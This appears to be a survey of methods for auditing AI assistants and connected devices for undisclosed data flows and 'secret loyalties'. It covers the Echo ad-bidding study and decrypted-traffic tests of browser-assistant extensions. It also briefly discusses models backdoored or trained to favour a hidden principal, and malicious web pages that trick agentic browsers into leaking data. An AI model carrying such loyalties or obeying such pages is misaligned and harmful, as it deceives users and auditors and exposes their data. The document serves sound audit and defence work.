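# Detecting undisclosed data flows and hidden loyalties in deployed AI assistants

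## What the audits look for and the three methods they borrow

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model usually runs on a company's servers rather than the user's device. People share medical worries, contracts and source code with assistants, and they let agents (assistants that act through other software) search, buy and write for them. Users see the reply but not where their words were sent or which instructions and training shaped the answer. Academic researchers, security companies and government agencies try to find this out from outside the company. Most of their methods come from older research on smart speakers, televisions and other internet-connected household devices, known as the Internet of Things (IoT). IoT researchers record network traffic, compare runs that differ in one known respect, and reverse-engineer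 the software.

### What an assistant can conceal

An assistant may pass users' data to someone else, a paying company may influence its advice, or the model itself may favour some person, company or state. Evidence of one of these problems is not evidence of the others. For example, a chatbot may give impartial advice even though its web page is full of advertising trackers, and a model that favours one government in every answer may not send its users' data anywhere unusual.

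An undisclosed data flow is a transfer of user data to a recipient, or for a purpose, that nobody has clearly told the user about. In *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, Leith (2026) recorded what an iPhone in Ireland exchanged with Apple while a test user searched for things like "diabetes app". Users would expect Apple to receive these searches, but its servers also used them to choose adverts, without asking for consent. Leith summarises the EU rule on what users must be told about data stored on a handset: the information must be clear, comprehensive and easy to find, and must state the purposes.

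Many data flows to other companies are disclosed. OpenAI, for example, has a help article on how it shares data to promote itself on other companies' sites and apps. It is debatable whether a help article counts as clear notice for someone who never opens it.

Paid influence does not require a data flow. Unlike a labelled advert beside an answer, an unlabelled preference for a sponsor's product inside the answer is undisclosed. The preference may come from a single line in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. An operator can add such a line one day and delete it the next without changing the model.

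A hidden loyalty is a property of the model itself. The definition comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which uses the term "secret loyalty". A model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. A loyalty that a developer writes openly into a model's published behaviour specification does not count. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, states the further condition that someone must have caused the tendency intentionally.

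The literature uses "principal" and "secret loyalty" in more than one sense. In law and economics, the principal is the party an agent is supposed to represent, and *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of agents that face an opponent on someone's behalf, uses the word that way. In a hidden loyalty, the principal is somebody else, whom the user may never have heard of. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with models, reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for an attacker across many situations with no trigger. They put two other problems in separate categories: backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a particular phrase, and systematic political bias, which they consider the least worrying because ordinary evaluations find it fairly easily. Kwon and colleagues use the term more broadly. As Forethought explains, the loyalties they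 describe range from a narrow trigger with one fixed action to a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal.

Intent is the hardest part of the definition to establish. A model may praise a company because someone trained it to, or because the text it learned from happened to praise that company, and the replies could be identical. Behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right. For example, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions, but that doesn't show whether anyone intended it to. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* compares loyalties with emergent misalignment (bad behaviour that nobody planned) and points out one advantage for auditors. A loyalty has a specific beneficiary, so an auditor can list candidates and test them.

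### How the methods work on connected devices

Traffic interception means recording what a device, app or web page sends over the network. The researcher connects the device to a router she controls, performs one action, such as a voice command, and saves all the traffic, labelled with that action. A device normally looks up a domain name before it opens a connection, so the recording contains the name, and public registers show who owns it.

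Ren, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices*, did this with 81 devices in laboratories in the United States and Britain, over 34,586 controlled experiments. Of the 81 devices, 72 contacted at least one organisation other than the manufacturer. That figure sounds worse than it is because it includes support parties, which rent out computing and delivery capacity, as well as third parties such as advertising and analytics firms. The American devices contacted 98 support-party destinations and 7 third-party ones. Some of the other contacts are harder to excuse. Nearly all the televisions contacted Netflix, although nobody had set up a Netflix account on them.

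A support party is still well placed to watch a household. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) reports that 99.75% of the traffic from 77 Chinese devices stayed inside China, but that most of the devices relied on a few large companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Tencent.

Most apps and many devices encrypt the content they exchange with a server using TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. A recording of encrypted traffic shows the endpoint (the address the traffic goes to), the timing and the volume, but not the payload (the content). Even so, Ren and colleagues could reliably infer what the user or the device was doing from the traffic of 30 of the 81 devices.

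A researcher can read the payload by routing traffic through a decrypting proxy. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that the device checks. The proxy presents a substitute certificate, decrypts and logs what arrives, and passes it on to the real server over a second connection. Researchers can set their own phones to trust the proxy's certificate, and many apps then accept it. Others use certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates specified by the developer and otherwise break off the connection. Leith notes that Apple's system processes typically do this even when the phone's settings trust the proxy. *Haystack* (2015), a traffic recorder for Android phones that decrypts with the user's consent, lets such connections through unread and can record only that they took place. Ren and colleagues gave up on proxies because most attempts failed, the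 successful ones revealed little more, and several devices malfunctioned, which would have spoiled the measurements.

A differential test compares two runs that differ in one known respect, so that the auditor can attribute a difference in outcome to it. In *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024) tested automatic content recognition on Samsung and LG televisions, a feature that captures what is on the screen and matches it against a library of known programmes. They ran each set logged in and logged out, and with tracking allowed and refused. Logging out made no material difference, but refusing tracking stopped all traffic to the recognition servers. With tracking allowed, the British LG set exchanged about 4,760 kilobytes with its recognition server during the broadcast-television test, almost as much when used as a screen for a laptop or games console,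 and about 265 kilobytes on its home page. The team did not decrypt the contents of the traffic. They identified the servers by the letters "acr" in their names, and the comparison between tracking allowed and refused is much of the evidence that they identified the right ones.

Websites and chatbots behave less regularly than televisions, since two identical visits may bring different adverts and two identical prompts may bring different answers. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes a remedy from earlier work on Google's adverts. The auditor runs the same profile twice and an altered profile once, then treats the difference between the identical runs as the noise that any real effect must exceed. The paper also recommends the permutation test, in which the auditor measures the difference between, for example, twenty runs with a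 trait and twenty without. The auditor then shuffles the labels at random many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original. If that happens in only one shuffle out of a hundred, chance is a poor explanation for the original difference.

Their paper also gives the comparison a formal basis. Call the sensitive input H, and call the remaining inputs, and the outputs that the auditor sees, L. The system has the property of *noninterference* if any two runs with the same L inputs produce the same L outputs, whatever H was:

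same L inputs ⇒ same L outputs, for every choice of H.

Tschantz and colleagues prove that an analyst who can neither inspect nor fully control the system cannot detect a violation with certainty. They also prove that interference exists exactly when a change in H, with everything else fixed, can cause a change in the L outputs. Detecting data use from outside the system is therefore a problem of causal inference, and its answers are probabilistic.

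Firmware analysis examines the software stored in a device, and the same techniques work on phone apps and software packages. The analyst obtains the program from an update file or a memory chip, unpacks it, and searches it for internet addresses and the functions that use them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did this with the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made hospital monitor. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that all three versions of the firmware contained a fixed internet address, which public records assign to a university unconnected to the maker. The agency then tested the monitor on a closed network, using a fictitious patient and a machine at that address. The monitor connected to the machine on startup and began streaming the patient's data.

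### The path of a prompt

The user's device handles only the first step of a request to an AI assistant. The app or web page sends the prompt, often with identifiers and other context, to the provider's servers. Software there adds the system prompt and earlier parts of the conversation, then passes the combined text to the model. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a database lookup.

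The model does not run tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it emits a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. Where that software runs greatly affects what an auditor can observe. Client tools run in the developer's application, where the developer can log every call. Server tools, which at Anthropic include web search and code execution, run inside the provider's infrastructure. The developer receives the provider's record of what ran but cannot observe the traffic directly.

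In server-side forwarding, a provider sends data from its own servers to another company, out of sight of the user's device. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* discloses an example. When a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, ChatGPT may rewrite the question as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and send that to another company's search service, followed by narrower queries. It may also add the user's general location. A recording of network traffic on the researcher's laptop would show an encrypted connection to OpenAI but no trace of the search company.

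The company named on an assistant may not be the one that runs the model, either. DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?* explains that the chat service sends requests to Anthropic, OpenAI and the hosting company together.ai, along with the date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units.

| Stage | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|
| App or web page on the user's device | Endpoints, timing and volume; the payload too, if a decrypting proxy works; the app's code |
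| Provider's servers | Nothing directly: neither the system prompt nor any forwarding |
| Model | Its answers; for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the weights as well |
| Client tools | Every call, for whoever controls the application |
| Server tools | What the provider chooses to report |

Interception and firmware analysis thus cover the top row and some of the client tools. Differential tests cover more, because the auditor needs only inputs and outputs, and processing on the hidden servers may affect the outputs. There is no real equivalent of firmware analysis for model weights. Security tools can flag a change to program code, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training data can bias a model without leaving obvious traces in the finished system.

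### Steps of inference

An audit can claim, in increasing order of strength, that data could be sent, was sent, was received, or was used. Code that contains an address and a function for transmitting to it shows only that data could be sent. A recording of the traffic shows that something was sent, and a decrypted payload shows what it was. Showing that the data was received requires a reply from the other end or the recipient's own records.

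The findings on the hospital monitor do not prove that the university ever received a patient's record or did anything with one. CISA saw the monitor send out patient data on the closed network. At the university's real address, it saw the device try to connect but saw no communication. The security company Claroty, which took a monitor apart itself, found no file server at that address of the kind the update routine needs.

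Use is even harder to detect, and Tschantz and colleagues treat discovering what a website collects as only a first step towards detecting it. But an auditor can sometimes show that data was used without having seen the transfer. For example, researchers gave voice commands to Amazon's Echo speakers and inferred from later adverts that Amazon had used the data from those interactions.

The sequence for behaviour is shorter: an audit establishes first that the outputs differ, then what caused the difference, and then what the intent was. A well-run differential test can identify which input caused the difference, but not why it had that effect. Tschantz and colleagues recount an experiment in which a profile that appeared to belong to a gay man drew many more adverts for nursing schools. The profile caused the change, but nobody could see why. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*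 (2014), a study of Google's adverts with an automated testing tool, states that such results cannot assign responsibility to any one company in the advertising system or rule out an effect that nobody intended.

Even complete access to the code may leave intent in dispute. CISA called the monitor's fixed address a backdoor. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* attributes much the same code to bad design, mainly because the manufacturer prints the address in its manual and tells hospitals to assign it to their own monitoring computer on their internal network. If Claroty is right, patient data reaches the public internet only when a hospital has set up its network differently. The manual is strong evidence for Claroty's view, but it is not part of the firmware. Auditors who want to establish why a model favours someone will likewise need evidence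 from outside the model, such as training records, internal messages or testimony from the people who built it.

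## Amazon's Echo speakers: finding where voice data goes

In the winter of 2021–22, researchers from four American universities tried to find out what happened to people's requests after Echo smart speakers sent them to Amazon. They released a preprint, *Your Echos are Heard* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022), and then a revised conference paper, *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023). Amazon has since replaced much of the software they tested. Their study is still the clearest model of a device audit that combines traffic interception with a differential test, because they tried to follow the data past the point where interception stops working.

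### Ten speakers and one router

Echo speakers run Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Other companies can add voice apps called skills, and the Alexa store held more than 200,000 of them at the time. The team set up ten Echos, each with its own Amazon account, fresh browser profile and internet address. Nine accounts belonged to personas, invented users with a single interest each: connected cars, dating, fashion, pets, religion, smart homes, wine, health or navigation. For each persona, a script installed the fifty most-reviewed skills in the matching category, and a synthetic voice spoke the sample commands their developers had listed. The tenth account was the control, and the team installed no skills on its Echo and never spoke to it.

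All the speakers' traffic passed through a router built from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The script removed each skill before installing the next, so the researchers knew which skill caused each connection. They could not decrypt an unmodified Echo's traffic, and the device has no interface for inspecting traffic before encryption. They relied instead on the endpoints the Echo contacted, which they matched to companies.

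Four of the 450 skills failed to load. The other 446 all contacted Amazon, 31 of them also contacted a third party, and two also contacted their own developer. About 97% of the traffic went to Amazon. The third parties included Megaphone and Podtrac, which specialise in audio advertising and tracking. Six skills contacted such services even though they stream no audio and played no adverts, and the researchers could not explain why.

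This record shows little about where the data ended up, because Amazon interprets each command on its own servers and forwards the relevant words from there to the skill. The record does look fairly clean, and Iqbal and colleagues found less visible tracking than earlier studies had found on smart televisions.

The 2022 preprint also included an experiment, omitted from the conference paper, in which the team built a simulated Echo from Amazon's development kit and logged its outgoing data before encryption. They found that 326 of the 450 skills collected persistent identifiers, such as a user ID. The simulated Echo could not run streaming skills, and it communicated only with Amazon, so the logs showed what data was sent to Amazon but not where the data went next.

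### Advertising bids as indirect evidence

To study the second leg, the researchers looked at how much advertisers bid to show each persona an advert. Many websites sell advertising space by header bidding, an auction in which the visitor's browser collects the bids, so anyone who controls the browser can read them. Earlier research had found that advertisers tend to bid more for people they already know something about. If they bid more for a persona distinguished only by its conversations with an Echo, somebody had probably used the data from those conversations.

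The team picked 200 popular websites that used header bidding and visited them with each persona's browser, logged in to that persona's Amazon account. They made six rounds of visits after installing the skills and 25 more after speaking to them. All ten browsers visited at the same time from the same area, on identical hardware and software. The team counted only ad slots that loaded for every persona. They also discarded any changes the websites made to the browser profiles, so that the visits themselves could not affect the interests that advertisers inferred for a persona.

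Installing the skills made no discernible difference to the bids, but after the spoken commands, every persona had higher average bids than the control. The table gives prices per thousand views and the interests that Amazon listed when the researchers formally requested each account's data.

| Persona | Median bid | Mean bid | Adjusted p-value | Interests Amazon listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected car | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.026 | None |
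| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.030 | None |
| Fashion | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 | Beauty, fashion, video |
| Pets | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 | None |
| Religion | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.030 | None |
| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.225 | Electronics, DIY, kitchen, pet supplies |
| Wine | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.225 | None |
| Health | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 | Electronics, DIY |
| Navigation | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 | None |
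| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | – | None |

The p-values come from a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the bids and tests whether one group tends to rank above the other. They are adjusted because each of the nine comparisons could produce a significant result by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, six personas received significantly higher bids than the control. The effect for the navigation persona means, roughly, that a randomly chosen bid for that persona would be higher than a randomly chosen control bid about 70% of the time.

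The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, is much less informative because it compares the highest bids for the health persona with the mean bid for the control. The control's mean was five times its median, so it must also have had some bids far above its mean. The health persona's mean was only about twice the control's, and its bids as a whole were not significantly higher. A fair summary is that typical bids rose two- to fivefold for most personas.

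### What else could raise a bid

Christmas is the most obvious confound, because the visits before the spoken commands ended on 22 December and the later ones began on 28 December. Bids generally fell after the holiday, but the control went through the same holiday. It had the third-highest mean bid of the ten accounts in the last three rounds before the commands, at 0.539, and the second-lowest in the first three rounds after them, at 0.232. Most of the personas' bids also fell, but by less. The control's high ranking before the commands also makes it unlikely that its account or internet address had been unattractive to advertisers from the start.

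The design has two weaknesses, even with the control. First, each persona had only one account, as did the control, so the 25 rounds are repeated measurements of the same ten accounts. The permutation test that Tschantz and colleagues recommend would need many accounts in each group, assigned at random. Second, if something odd happened to the control account after Christmas, it would distort all nine comparisons without showing up in the p-values.

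The other weakness is that the control never spoke, so the comparison is between heavy Echo use and none. Advertisers might pay more for any active Amazon customer, whatever the customer talks about. A second control that asked only for timers and the weather would have separated the effect of what people say from the effect of using the device.

Amazon's own records list interests that match what some personas talked about, such as fashion for the fashion persona. This is the study's most direct evidence that Amazon used Echo interactions to profile people for advertising. But the listed interests don't match the bids well. Of the six personas with significantly higher bids, only the fashion persona had any listed interests, while the smart-home and health personas had listed interests without significantly higher bids. Either Amazon's reply to the data requests was incomplete, or something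 other than these interests affected the bids.

The adverts are weaker evidence. Among 255 adverts from Amazon, those for a dehumidifier appeared only to the health persona, which had an air-quality skill, and those for Dyson vacuum cleaners appeared only to the smart-home persona, which had the Dyson skill. But only the religion persona got adverts for Kindles, 14 times, so some adverts evidently reach just one account for no reason an outsider can see.

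### Did Amazon share the data?

There is much less evidence that Amazon shares Echo data with other companies than that it uses the data itself. The best-known evidence of sharing is cookie syncing, in which two companies match the identifiers each has stored in the same browser so that they can recognise the same person. The researchers saw 41 third parties sync their cookies with Amazon, and those companies sync with 247 others. The identifiers they observed were travelling towards Amazon, which did not sync its own cookies with any advertiser, so these numbers don't measure the spread of Echo data, although people often read them that way. The researchers also found the same behaviour by Amazon in web traffic that another project had recorded. Syncing would make it easier for companies to pass on a person's interests later, between servers, but nobody saw that happen.

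Iqbal and colleagues cite as further evidence that the companies that synced with Amazon bid more than the rest for most personas. Their figures do not support this argument very well. The syncing companies' mean bid for the control was also three times that of the others, although the control had told Alexa nothing. Companies with no visible link to Amazon also raised their mean bids for all nine personas, usually by a larger factor than the syncing companies did. The table of these bids also contains an error. It gives a median of 0.352 and a mean of 0.066 for the non-syncing companies' control bids, which is impossible for numbers that are never negative.

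The navigation persona gives better grounds for suspecting that data reached advertisers through Amazon's servers. Its skills contacted only Amazon, yet it drew significantly higher bids from advertisers. The speaker therefore did not directly send a third party the information that advertisers responded to. Amazon may, however, have used the information itself to place adverts on other sites, without sharing it.

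That is close to Amazon's own account. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say* quotes the company's reply to the preprint. Amazon acknowledged that purchases and song requests made through Alexa may influence the adverts it places on its own site and others. It denied sharing Alexa requests with advertising networks and called many of the conclusions "inaccurate inferences or speculation". The study can't refute that denial, but it does suggest that the acknowledgement was too narrow, because the personas bought nothing.

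The researchers worded their claim more carefully after the preprint, which stated that Amazon "processes voice data" to infer interests. The conference paper refers instead to "interaction data", which it defines as the metadata from installing and using skills. Neither version shows that Amazon analysed the sound of anyone's voice for advertising.

### What Amazon and the skill developers had disclosed

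Amazon's privacy policy clearly stated that it collected Alexa interactions. The researchers found nothing in that policy, the Alexa privacy pages or the device FAQs about using those interactions to target adverts. After the preprint appeared, Amazon disclosed this use in the privacy pages and the FAQs. By 2026, the *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* gave the example of someone asking for recipe ideas and then getting adverts for cooking utensils. This example goes further than the purchases and songs mentioned in the 2022 statement, and is much closer to what the study had inferred.

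The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit read the older documents differently. In *Gray v. Amazon.com* (2024), it upheld the dismissal of a suit by two Alexa users, agreeing with the lower court that Amazon's general Privacy Notice had made the advertising use sufficiently clear. The plaintiffs also pointed to Amazon's public denials that it used voice recordings for targeted advertising, but did not claim to have seen these before buying their devices. The ruling sets no precedent, and it concerned the meaning of a contract the plaintiffs had accepted. That is an easier test for a company to pass than whether an ordinary user would have known about the advertising use.

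The skills' developers disclosed less. Only 214 of the 450 skills linked to a privacy policy, and only 188 of the links worked. Of those 188 policies, 129 never mention Alexa or Amazon. The team compared the policies with the recorded endpoints and found that just 10 skills clearly disclosed where data went. The recipient that nearly all the others failed to name was Amazon. Anyone who talks to an Echo knows that Amazon is involved, so the figures for other recipients matter more. Thirty-two skills contacted a company other than Amazon. Ten of these had a privacy policy, and six of those policies disclosed at least one such company, counting vague disclosures.

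### Alexa since the audit

Amazon now offers Alexa+, which holds open-ended conversations, summarises files and remembers what people tell it. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, reports that it is free for all Prime members, and ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始* (2026) reported its launch in Japan in late October. Alexa+ can also share more information than the earlier Alexa. According to Amazon's FAQs, when someone asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, Alexa may give the skill's developer information from earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beaches.

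Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that a recording of each request goes to the company's cloud, and that customers can have recordings deleted after 18 months, after three months or as soon as Amazon has processed the request. With the last option, Amazon still keeps the text for 30 days after the chat ends. Deleting recordings and transcripts may also leave other records, such as the products someone searched for and the actions Alexa took. Those records resemble the metadata that the study was about, so deleting the audio would not necessarily have changed its results.

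Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the bidding experiment, either on the old Alexa or on Alexa+. The closest successor is *Echoes of Privacy*, by Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), including two members of the original team. The researchers put 24,530 queries to Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri over 20 months, without using third-party skills. They then requested each account's data and looked for labels such as "high income", rather than examining bids. Labels appeared for Alexa and Google Assistant, sometimes only after days, but not for Siri. Google also labelled some accounts that had never been used for a query.

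That last finding casts doubt on a smaller experiment in *From Speech to Data* (Ma and Chen, 2024). Ma and Chen built up Google profiles by automated browsing, stopped the browsing, and then gave a Google speaker neutral commands such as setting a timer. Up to five of the eight categories on Google's advertising settings page changed, and they concluded that Google uses voice data for profiling. But if Google's labels can appear late, or without any interaction, some of those changes might have happened anyway. A comparison with parallel profiles that were never used with the speaker would have shown how many.

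### Finding a substitute for bids in a chatbot audit

Personas are easy to use with chatbots. An auditor can open many accounts, using half to discuss mortgages and the rest to discuss neutral subjects, which avoids relying on a single control or on one that says nothing. It is harder to find a signal to replace the bids, which were useful because a party further along the chain produced them, the auditor could read them without anyone's cooperation, and there were many of them.

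Bids might still reveal data flows from a chatbot whose provider or web page passes information to advertising companies. If a chatbot shows its own adverts, the auditor could compare them between groups. The auditor could do the same with the adverts that some tools return to AI agents, which *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured. If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, the auditor could also compare its later recommendations, though differences would show that the provider used the data, not that it shared the data with anyone else. Researchers have tested browser assistants by planting invented personal details in web pages and looking for them in the outgoing traffic. This identifies the data exactly, but only as it leaves the device.

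Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues prefer requests for one's own data because they avoid the noise of an auction. But these requests depend on the company to report everything it has inferred, and an auditor who suspects concealment cannot assume that it will. In the Echo study, Amazon listed no interests for five of the six personas whose bids had clearly risen. Bids also miss some uses of data, because they respond only to uses that matter to advertisers. If a provider trained a model on private conversations, or gave them to a government, advert prices would probably not change.

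## AI browser assistants: what they send from the pages a user opens

Browser assistants are easier to audit than smart speakers because they run on a computer the researcher controls. Most are extensions, small programs added to a browser such as Chrome. They summarise the page on the screen, answer questions about it, or write their own answer beside Google's search results. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (USENIX Security 2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues examined nine popular assistants. They decrypted what the extensions sent, then tested whether the assistants used personal details the team had planted. Their earlier preprint also covered a tenth assistant, Wiseone.

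### Why the extension can read the page and the auditor can read the traffic

An extension can insert scripts into every page the user opens. Those scripts read the page after the browser has decrypted and assembled it, so encryption between the browser and the website doesn't keep them out. Once someone has logged in to a hospital's website with her password, the extension can read her records too. It can also read text she hasn't scrolled to and whatever she has typed into a form.

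This arrangement also helps the auditor because Chrome, unlike an Echo, lets the user add a decrypting proxy's certificate to those it trusts. Vekaria and colleagues added one and recorded the contents of the requests as well as their destinations. Many of the requests carried a label showing that they came from the extension's background script rather than the website, which may have its own trackers.

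The proxy exposed system prompts in the traffic of four extensions. One prompt, from an assistant called HARPA, included the user's name and location.

All but one of the assistants sent requests to their own company's servers, which in many cases then called a model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The researchers could not record those calls, but they could tell where the text was probably going because the requests from the browser named the model. The exception was ChatGPT for Google, which sent prompts straight from the browser to the user's ChatGPT account.

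### Medical records and a tax form

The researchers chose ten public websites, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten private ones, including a university health portal, Gmail, Facebook, a bank and a site with student records. They logged in to the private sites with their own accounts. On each site they opened a page, asked the assistant to summarise it, and asked a follow-up question about its content.

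In this experiment, the assistants sent each page out of the browser after someone had asked for help with it. According to the preprint, none of the assistants monitored clicks, scrolling or navigation when they were not in use. However, Sider and an extension called Copilot: AI Assistant responded to Google searches without the user opening either assistant.

The assistants varied a lot in what they sent when asked. HARPA sent the full code of the page on all twenty sites. Several assistants sent enough of the health portal to answer questions about a patient's medical history, and some collected whole email threads. Only Merlin, which had about a million installations, also captured what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax agency's refund page. The number went to Merlin's own servers, and nothing in the study shows that it went further.

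Perplexity's extension sent the page's address instead of its contents, and the company's servers then fetched the page. Those servers were not logged in as the user, so they got only what a stranger would see. UC Davis' article about the study, *Big Help or Big Brother?*, quotes Vekaria calling it the most private assistant they found. But the extension can't summarise private pages. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website, so users could still get summaries of private pages if they chose to share them.

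The assistants also gave incomplete answers about pages on Netflix, Tinder and Chase. The preprint attributes this to the extensions failing to capture parts of the pages, rather than to caution.

### What the assistant needs

An AI browser assistant needs the text of a medical record to summarize it. If the assistant's model runs on a server, the assistant has to send the text there, and a user who asks for the summary can reasonably expect that. Sending the full code of the page is harder to justify, since much of it never appears on the screen. A social security number in a form isn't needed to summarize the page, although an assistant that helps people fill in forms might need some of the entries.

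In some cases, it is less clear whether the assistant needs the data it sends. Monica, Sider and Merlin sent Google's search results to their own servers along with the user's query, which probably improves the answers. HARPA and Copilot kept the whole chat history in the browser and sent all of it with every new query. That gives the model context, but it can also send unrelated conversations, such as last month's conversation about a divorce when the user asks about a recipe.

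Some browser assistants sent analytics companies data that the assistants did not need to answer users. Vekaria and colleagues found that Merlin sent users' prompts to Google Analytics word for word. Merlin and Sider also sent chat identifiers to Google Analytics, while TinaMind sent such identifiers to a different Google address. The researchers point out that this second address lets Google connect the data with its own cookies, and so with a person's activity on other Google services. They also warn that developers could use the data to target adverts. The recordings show that Google received the data, but not that anyone used it that way.

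HARPA and MaxAI sent data to Mixpanel, another analytics company, including the addresses of pages the user had opened. Mixpanel also offers session replay, which records what a web page displays and what the user does on it. The UC Davis article describes the data transfer as if Mixpanel had recorded everything on the user's screen, but the preprint's evidence covers only page addresses, identifiers and a log of events such as "page_view" and "chat_ask".

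Whether these flows were undisclosed depends on what the developers told users. According to the preprint, Merlin declared that it collected personal information and location, but not website content. Perplexity declared that it collected no data, although its extension sent queries and page addresses to the company. This was one of the least accurate declarations, even though Perplexity behaved best on private pages. HARPA declared website content and browsing history, but its Chrome store page also stated "we do not collect or sell userdata".

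The researchers call HARPA's behaviour a clear violation of its own stated practices. HARPA's developer could reply that it processes pages without keeping them, which the researchers can't check with a proxy. The preprint also states that some assistants violated HIPAA and FERPA, the American laws on health and student records. This is doubtful, since those laws mainly bind healthcare providers, insurers and schools, not the maker of a program that a patient or student installs herself.

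### A rich man who likes horses

To test whether the assistants built profiles, the researchers invented a user, a rich man in southern California who was born in 1989 and liked horses. They picked an unusual hobby because an assistant might recommend a common one, such as hiking, to anybody.

The researchers revealed the test user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests one at a time, and followed each with a yes-or-no question. For example, they mentioned a $100 million mansion and a private jet, then asked "Am I rich?" Afterwards they repeated all five questions together and asked for three holiday activities. If at least one activity involved horses, they counted the answer as personalised. They then asked again in a new browser tab, which is a more informative test because an assistant that remembers a detail in the same tab may only be rereading the conversation.

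The team revealed the details in three ways:

- **Search:** they typed the details into Google or the assistant's chat.
- **Browse:** they visited ten web pages that hinted at the details, without using the assistant.
- **Summarise:** they visited the same pages and had the assistant summarise each one.

In a control run they asked the questions without having revealed anything. They ran each test three times and reported the majority result.

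The table combines the conference version's main findings with details from the preprint.

| Assistant | Page data it sent | Use of the planted details |
|---|---|---|
| Monica | Page content | All five, also in a new tab |
| Sider | Page content | All five, also in a new tab |
| ChatGPT for Google | Page content, to ChatGPT | All five after searches, according to the preprint |
| Copilot | Full page code | All five after searches, according to the preprint |
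| HARPA | Full page code | Same tab only |
| Merlin | Page content and form entries | Inconsistent |
| MaxAI | Page content | Inconsistent |
| TinaMind | Incomplete page content | No strong evidence |
| Perplexity | Page address | No strong evidence |

The paper's preprint lists four assistants as profiling users on everything, but the conference version lists only Monica and Sider.

In the preprint's control run, Monica and Sider answered yes to the questions about age and horses, and suggested activities with horses, before the researchers had told them anything about the user. Both gave exactly the same answers to the five questions after the browsing test, so those answers are no evidence that either assistant had built a profile from the pages the user visited.

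The researchers suggest that the two assistants may have learned from the questions themselves, since "Do I like Equestrian Sports?" is a fairly strong hint. If so, the assistants retained information from one tab to the next. Another possible explanation is that the right answer to all five questions was yes, so an assistant that tends to agree would appear to know the user. Data from earlier tests may also have carried over, because some assistants required a Google account, which the team had to reuse, and the team acknowledges that a company might keep data on its servers after the user deletes it.

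The evidence from searches is stronger. After the team stated the details outright, Monica and Sider also answered yes about location, gender and wealth, which they had not done in the control. This shows that the assistants used what the user had typed. There is much less evidence that they learned about users from their browsing.

### Use is not sale

When an assistant recommends polo in a new tab, either the extension or the company behind the assistant has probably stored something about the user. Many people would consider this a useful memory feature. Unlike the advertisers' bids in the Echo study, the recommendation comes from the same service that received the detail, so it is not evidence that the service sold the detail to anyone else.

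The absence of personalised answers doesn't clear an assistant either. TinaMind showed no sign of knowing the user, and still sent identifiers to Google.

Researchers have since used planted details to test assistants outside the browser. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits five commercial AI agents using invented accounts, two ways of giving them a history, and three memory settings. Its software operates the ordinary web pages of products such as Gemini and Replika, because their programming interfaces (APIs) lack the long-term memory that the audit is meant to test.

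### Browsers with an assistant built in

Perplexity and OpenAI have also released browsers with built-in assistants, Comet and Atlas. Several teams have tested whether a malicious web page can trick such browsers into giving away data. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that four of seven AI browsers were vulnerable, and *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) found that agents, including those in Comet and Atlas, could carry data from one website to another. There is less published work on what data the browsers' makers receive.

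The clearest test of Comet appears in a blog post, *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers*. The author switched off the assistant and every option in the privacy and security settings, then typed the address of his own website. Using a decrypting proxy, he saw Comet send that address to a Perplexity server that supplies suggestions. He got the same result with a newer version on 27 June 2026. This is one person's test, documented with a single website, but he lists the steps and version numbers so that others can repeat it.

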